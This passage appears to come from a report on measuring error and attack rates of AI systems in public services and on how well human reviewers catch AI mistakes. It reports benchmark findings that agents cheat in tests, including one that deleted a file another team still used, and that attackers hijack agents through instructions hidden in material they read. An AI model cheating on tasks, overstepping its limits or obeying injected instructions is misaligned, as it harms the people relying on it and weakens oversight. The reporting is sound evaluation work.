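Each column allows a fair comparison between models, but the columns should not be compared with each other because they seem to use different units. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% is for a single attempt, and a person who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. The tracker's results for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads seem to cover several attempts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attackers defeated Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, apparently within 15 attempts, which would be about 17% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

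The cheating test uses 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is just above that range and has its own margin of error, so the evidence that Opus cheats less than Neon is fairly weak. Opus clearly cheats less than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs.

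Results from other testers show that a cheating rate means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs for five models in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the institute used different tasks and mostly older models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites a US government finding of cheating in 0.3% of all records from one cybersecurity benchmark, and another study's figure of 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's own figure is 37.1% of successful runs, or about 15% of all runs, since only 41.5% of runs succeeded.

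Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its results are more independent than those in a system card. However, a benefits department can't use them to learn how often a model will leave out a condition, because none of the benchmarks described here measures that.

### How to settle a dispute over a claimed rate

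Suppose a supplier claims that its benefits chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer less than once in 1,000 times, and an advice charity doubts it. They would first have to agree on what counts as seriously wrong, perhaps an answer that could cost someone more than £100 if they followed it. They would also have to agree to count individual answers rather than conversations, and decide whether refusals count as answers.

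An independent tester would then draw a random sample of real questions from the service, with personal details removed. Questions written by the supplier would be unsuitable, as would a public benchmark that the developer might have used in training. If specialists checked 3,000 answers and found no serious errors, that would support the claim. Ten serious errors would be strong evidence against it, because a system that met the target would produce that many in 3,000 answers only about 0.1% of the time. With two or three errors, the tester would need a larger sample. The charity might also want separate samples for groups such as disabled claimants, and each group would need its own 3,000 answers with no serious errors to meet the same standard.

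For a claim about attacks, the tester would instead have to state how skilled the attackers were, how many attempts each could make and how long they had. The tester would also have to report how many attackers succeeded, as well as how many attempts did. The result would hold only for attackers of that kind.

Any of these results can go out of date when the developer changes the model or the department changes its instructions or documents. Repeating the full test after every change would be expensive, but a smaller test can show whether the new version fails more often. The tester puts the same 2,000 questions to the old and new versions and looks only at those where only one version fails. Suppose the new version fails on 40 of these and the old version on 20. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only a little over 1% of the time, so the department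 would have good reason to keep the old version until someone found the cause.

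## Whether human checking catches the errors that remain

A department can use tests to estimate how often its system fails, but somebody still has to correct the failures. The Home Office relies on caseworkers to read the evidence behind each AI summary. The White House's rules call for human review of some high-impact decisions, and developers tell users to apply their own judgment. With GOV.UK Chat, only the member of the public who asked the question checks the answer, after a warning that AI can make mistakes.

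A department can meet a strict limit on risk with an imperfect model if its reviewers catch nearly every error. In that case, the Home Office can also fairly say that its officials make the decisions. But the service will fail almost as often as the model does if reviewers miss most errors.

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, r the share that somebody reviews, and d the share of errors that reviewers catch when they see them. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is:

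p(1 − rd)

Suppose 9% of outputs are wrong and reviewers check every output. If they catch 70% of the errors, 2.7% of outputs remain wrong, compared with 6% if they catch a third.

Reviewers also change some correct outputs into wrong ones. If they do this to a share b of the correct outputs they see, they add (1 − p)rb to the total. With b at 2%, the 2.7% in the example becomes about 4.5%.

### Checking every output or only a sample

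Checking every output removes errors, while checking a small random sample, such as the 0.3% of asylum summaries in Open Rights Group's estimate, mainly shows how common they are. The measured error rate depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. In a sample of 1,000 outputs with 90 errors, reviewers who catch 70% will find 63 and report an error rate of 6.3% instead of 9%. A sample can still reduce future errors if it reveals a recurring fault that the developer can fix.

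A department can also choose which outputs to review. Suppose half of all errors occur in the 10% of outputs that concern complicated cases. If reviewers checked only those outputs and caught 70% of the errors in them, the overall error rate would fall from 9% to about 5.9%. Reviewing a random tenth of outputs would reduce it only to about 8.4%.

### How often people accept wrong advice

In *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits answered multiple-choice questions about food assistance without looking anything up. The 31 who worked alone got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question and averaged 70%. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

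Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot were right 18.5% of the time, compared with 38% for those who answered the same questions without suggestions. On easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% to 30%, though there were only four of these. Many caseworkers who could have answered correctly evidently followed the chatbot instead. Their opinions of its accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy.

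Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time averaged only 76% accuracy, lower than the chatbot would have achieved alone.

Law students caught most of the mistakes made by an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to passages in the court files. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 students review debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. Students used the assistant in half the reviews, and were more accurate and 26% faster with it than without it.

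Doctors did much worse in a study summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

The best results came from military cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets followed the AI, compared with 18.2% of the public.

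| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together | Wrong AI output accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues: caseworkers | 49% right | 53–100%, set by the researchers | 70% | Up to about 81% |
| Worledge and colleagues: law students | 88% | 93% | 94% | Less than half |
| PcMED Project: doctors | Not reported | 14 of 18 drafts sound, by design | Not reported | 67% |
| *What is Human in Judgment?*: cadets | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 8% on easy tasks |

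The law students' figures are simple averages over seven legal requirements. The caseworkers' 81% is an upper limit because some may have chosen a wrong answer other than the chatbot's.

Experiments may exaggerate how much people over-rely on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online participants made judgments in which they had no stake. But wrong suggestions can still mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

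### When a reviewer makes the system worse

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who takes advice from an AI. Let h be the person's accuracy alone and a the AI's. Let T be how often the person follows right advice, and F how often they follow wrong advice. Their joint accuracy is:

ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aT

When a person checks an AI's answer, the final answer can be correct in three ways: both are right, the person rejects the AI's mistake, or the AI corrects the person's mistake. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where the model had low confidence, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

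Suppose staff working alone are right 60% of the time and the AI alone is right 85% of the time. Together they are right about 81% of the time, much better than the staff but worse than the AI. In every 100 cases, staff correct about 3.5 of the AI's mistakes and change about 7.8 of its right answers to wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. When people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

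If staff working alone are right 80% of the time, joint accuracy rises to about 86%, slightly higher than the AI's. The formula assumes people and the AI make mistakes independently. In practice they often make mistakes on the same questions, which makes the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

### Why errors get through

A chatbot's mistakes can be hard to notice because they are well written. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this a "fluency trap". It describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients. Doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower, so the training did not fully protect them. But the trial did not isolate the effect of fluency, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly.

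Reviewers probably become less alert when errors are rare. Someone who has approved 200 good summaries has little reason to expect a fault in the next one. In the experiments with doctors and radiologists, between about a fifth and a half of the test outputs contained errors, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in a service where they are less common. However, Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers agreed with the chatbot about equally often whether it was good or bad, at least over 45 questions.

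Reviewers' expectations can also affect which errors they catch. Human-AI Coevolution's *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes research on civil servants in which participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow its advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. A reviewer who did the same might correct many errors and still leave the discriminatory ones.

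People also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This makes omissions a particular problem, because a caseworker has to read the transcript or remember the episode to notice that an asylum summary leaves out an episode of torture.

A second AI model is not yet a good substitute for a human checker. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges would score a flawed medical note below an otherwise identical sound one. The judges did so for 79–94% of notes with added or altered facts but only 50–63% of those with omissions, where guessing would give 50%. In a study the paper cites, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

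### The time that checking takes

If a tool saves s minutes per case and a full check takes v minutes, reviewing a share r of cases leaves an average saving of:

s − rv

The Home Office's summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes, not counting the specialists' checks. If comparing each summary with the transcript took 23 minutes, the saving would disappear. A department that has promised to save money therefore has a reason to keep checks short.

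In medical messaging, AI drafts can save very little time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing the drafts might offset. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The AI also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study also saved almost no time, taking a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without.

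The law students were faster because they could check evidence the assistant had highlighted, such as a date, instead of searching for it across many pages. The time savings were smaller, and not statistically significant, for tracing who had owned a debt, which takes more reasoning.

### What the government learned from Assist

Assist is a generative AI tool that the UK government built for its communications staff, who use it in more than 200 organisations. Its developers published their lessons in Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025). They had surveyed and interviewed users, studied samples of their anonymised requests, and listed more than 100 ways the tool could cause trouble, from which they chose 33 to monitor as priorities.

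Many of these risks come from ordinary working habits. In one of the toolkit's invented examples, a manager has to check an AI's scores for job applications. The scores and reasons look plausible, and she assumes her employer would not provide an unreliable tool, so she changes nothing. She has officially reviewed every score but may have caught no errors. In another example, an analyst with an urgent deadline looks for obvious mistakes in an AI-written briefing but doesn't compare it with official sources.

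Assist's developers concluded that reviewers need relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to challenge the AI. Asylum caseworkers may have the expertise, but most who answered the inspectors' survey said their managers put quantity first. Assist's developers introduced mandatory training and ready-made prompts, and they meet every fortnight to discuss risks. They advise other teams not to rely on human oversight alone. Their advice is sensible and draws on practical experience, but it is based on user research and thought experiments rather than measurements of how many errors Assist's users catch.

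### Aids to checking

Explanations, a popular remedy, often make people trust the AI more whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the fullest display raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because they agreed with it more often. They got no better at telling right advice from wrong, and always agreeing would have scored 75%. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

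Links to sources can make checking easier. Worledge's assistant first extracted quotes from the court files, and the software discarded any it could not find in the originals. The assistant then wrote its recommendation from the remaining quotes. The results are promising, but the experiment compared this assistant with no assistant, so it cannot show how much the links contributed. The assistant also didn't help with every kind of defect. Students caught 12 of 19 problems with debtors' addresses when they had the assistant and 13 when they didn't.

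*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* offers some evidence that confidence displays help reviewers. In this trial, 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice. One group also saw the model's score on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each answer, averaged across three other language models. This group's diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings could fail when all the models miss the same error, and a green rating on a wrong answer might make a reviewer less careful.

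Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Suppose one official and the AI judge each case separately, and a second official settles any disagreement without seeing either answer. If each official is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the result is right about 91% of the time. With the same figures, using the AI as an adviser gave about 86%. The second official would have to decide 29% of cases. If officials are right only 60% of the time, however, separate judgments are less accurate than taking the AI's advice (77% against 81%). The method also doesn't reduce the time the first official spends reading.

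To detect omissions, Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a consultation and then look for each one in the note. Their two versions flagged 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of sound notes. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions, but a caseworker could use a similar list to decide which parts of a transcript to reread.

### What a deployer would have to measure

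A department needs to know how many errors its own staff catch at their normal working speed before it counts human review as a safeguard. It could plant known errors among real outputs without telling reviewers which they are, and remove any that reviewers miss before they affect a decision. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, including omissions. Some of the experiments, including the one with caseworkers, used deliberate errors to measure how people respond to wrong advice. A department could also test whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert.

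If staff caught 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 60% and 78%. If 9% of outputs were wrong before review, about 2% to 3.6% would still be wrong afterwards. The department would also have to count the correct outputs that staff made wrong, measure the time they spent reviewing, and report the detection rate for the most harmful errors separately.

It could then compare the result with its limit on risk. To cut the error rate from 9% to 1%, reviewers would have to check everything, catch 89% of the errors and introduce none of their own. Of the groups in the table, only the cadets resisted wrong advice that often, and their tasks were easy.
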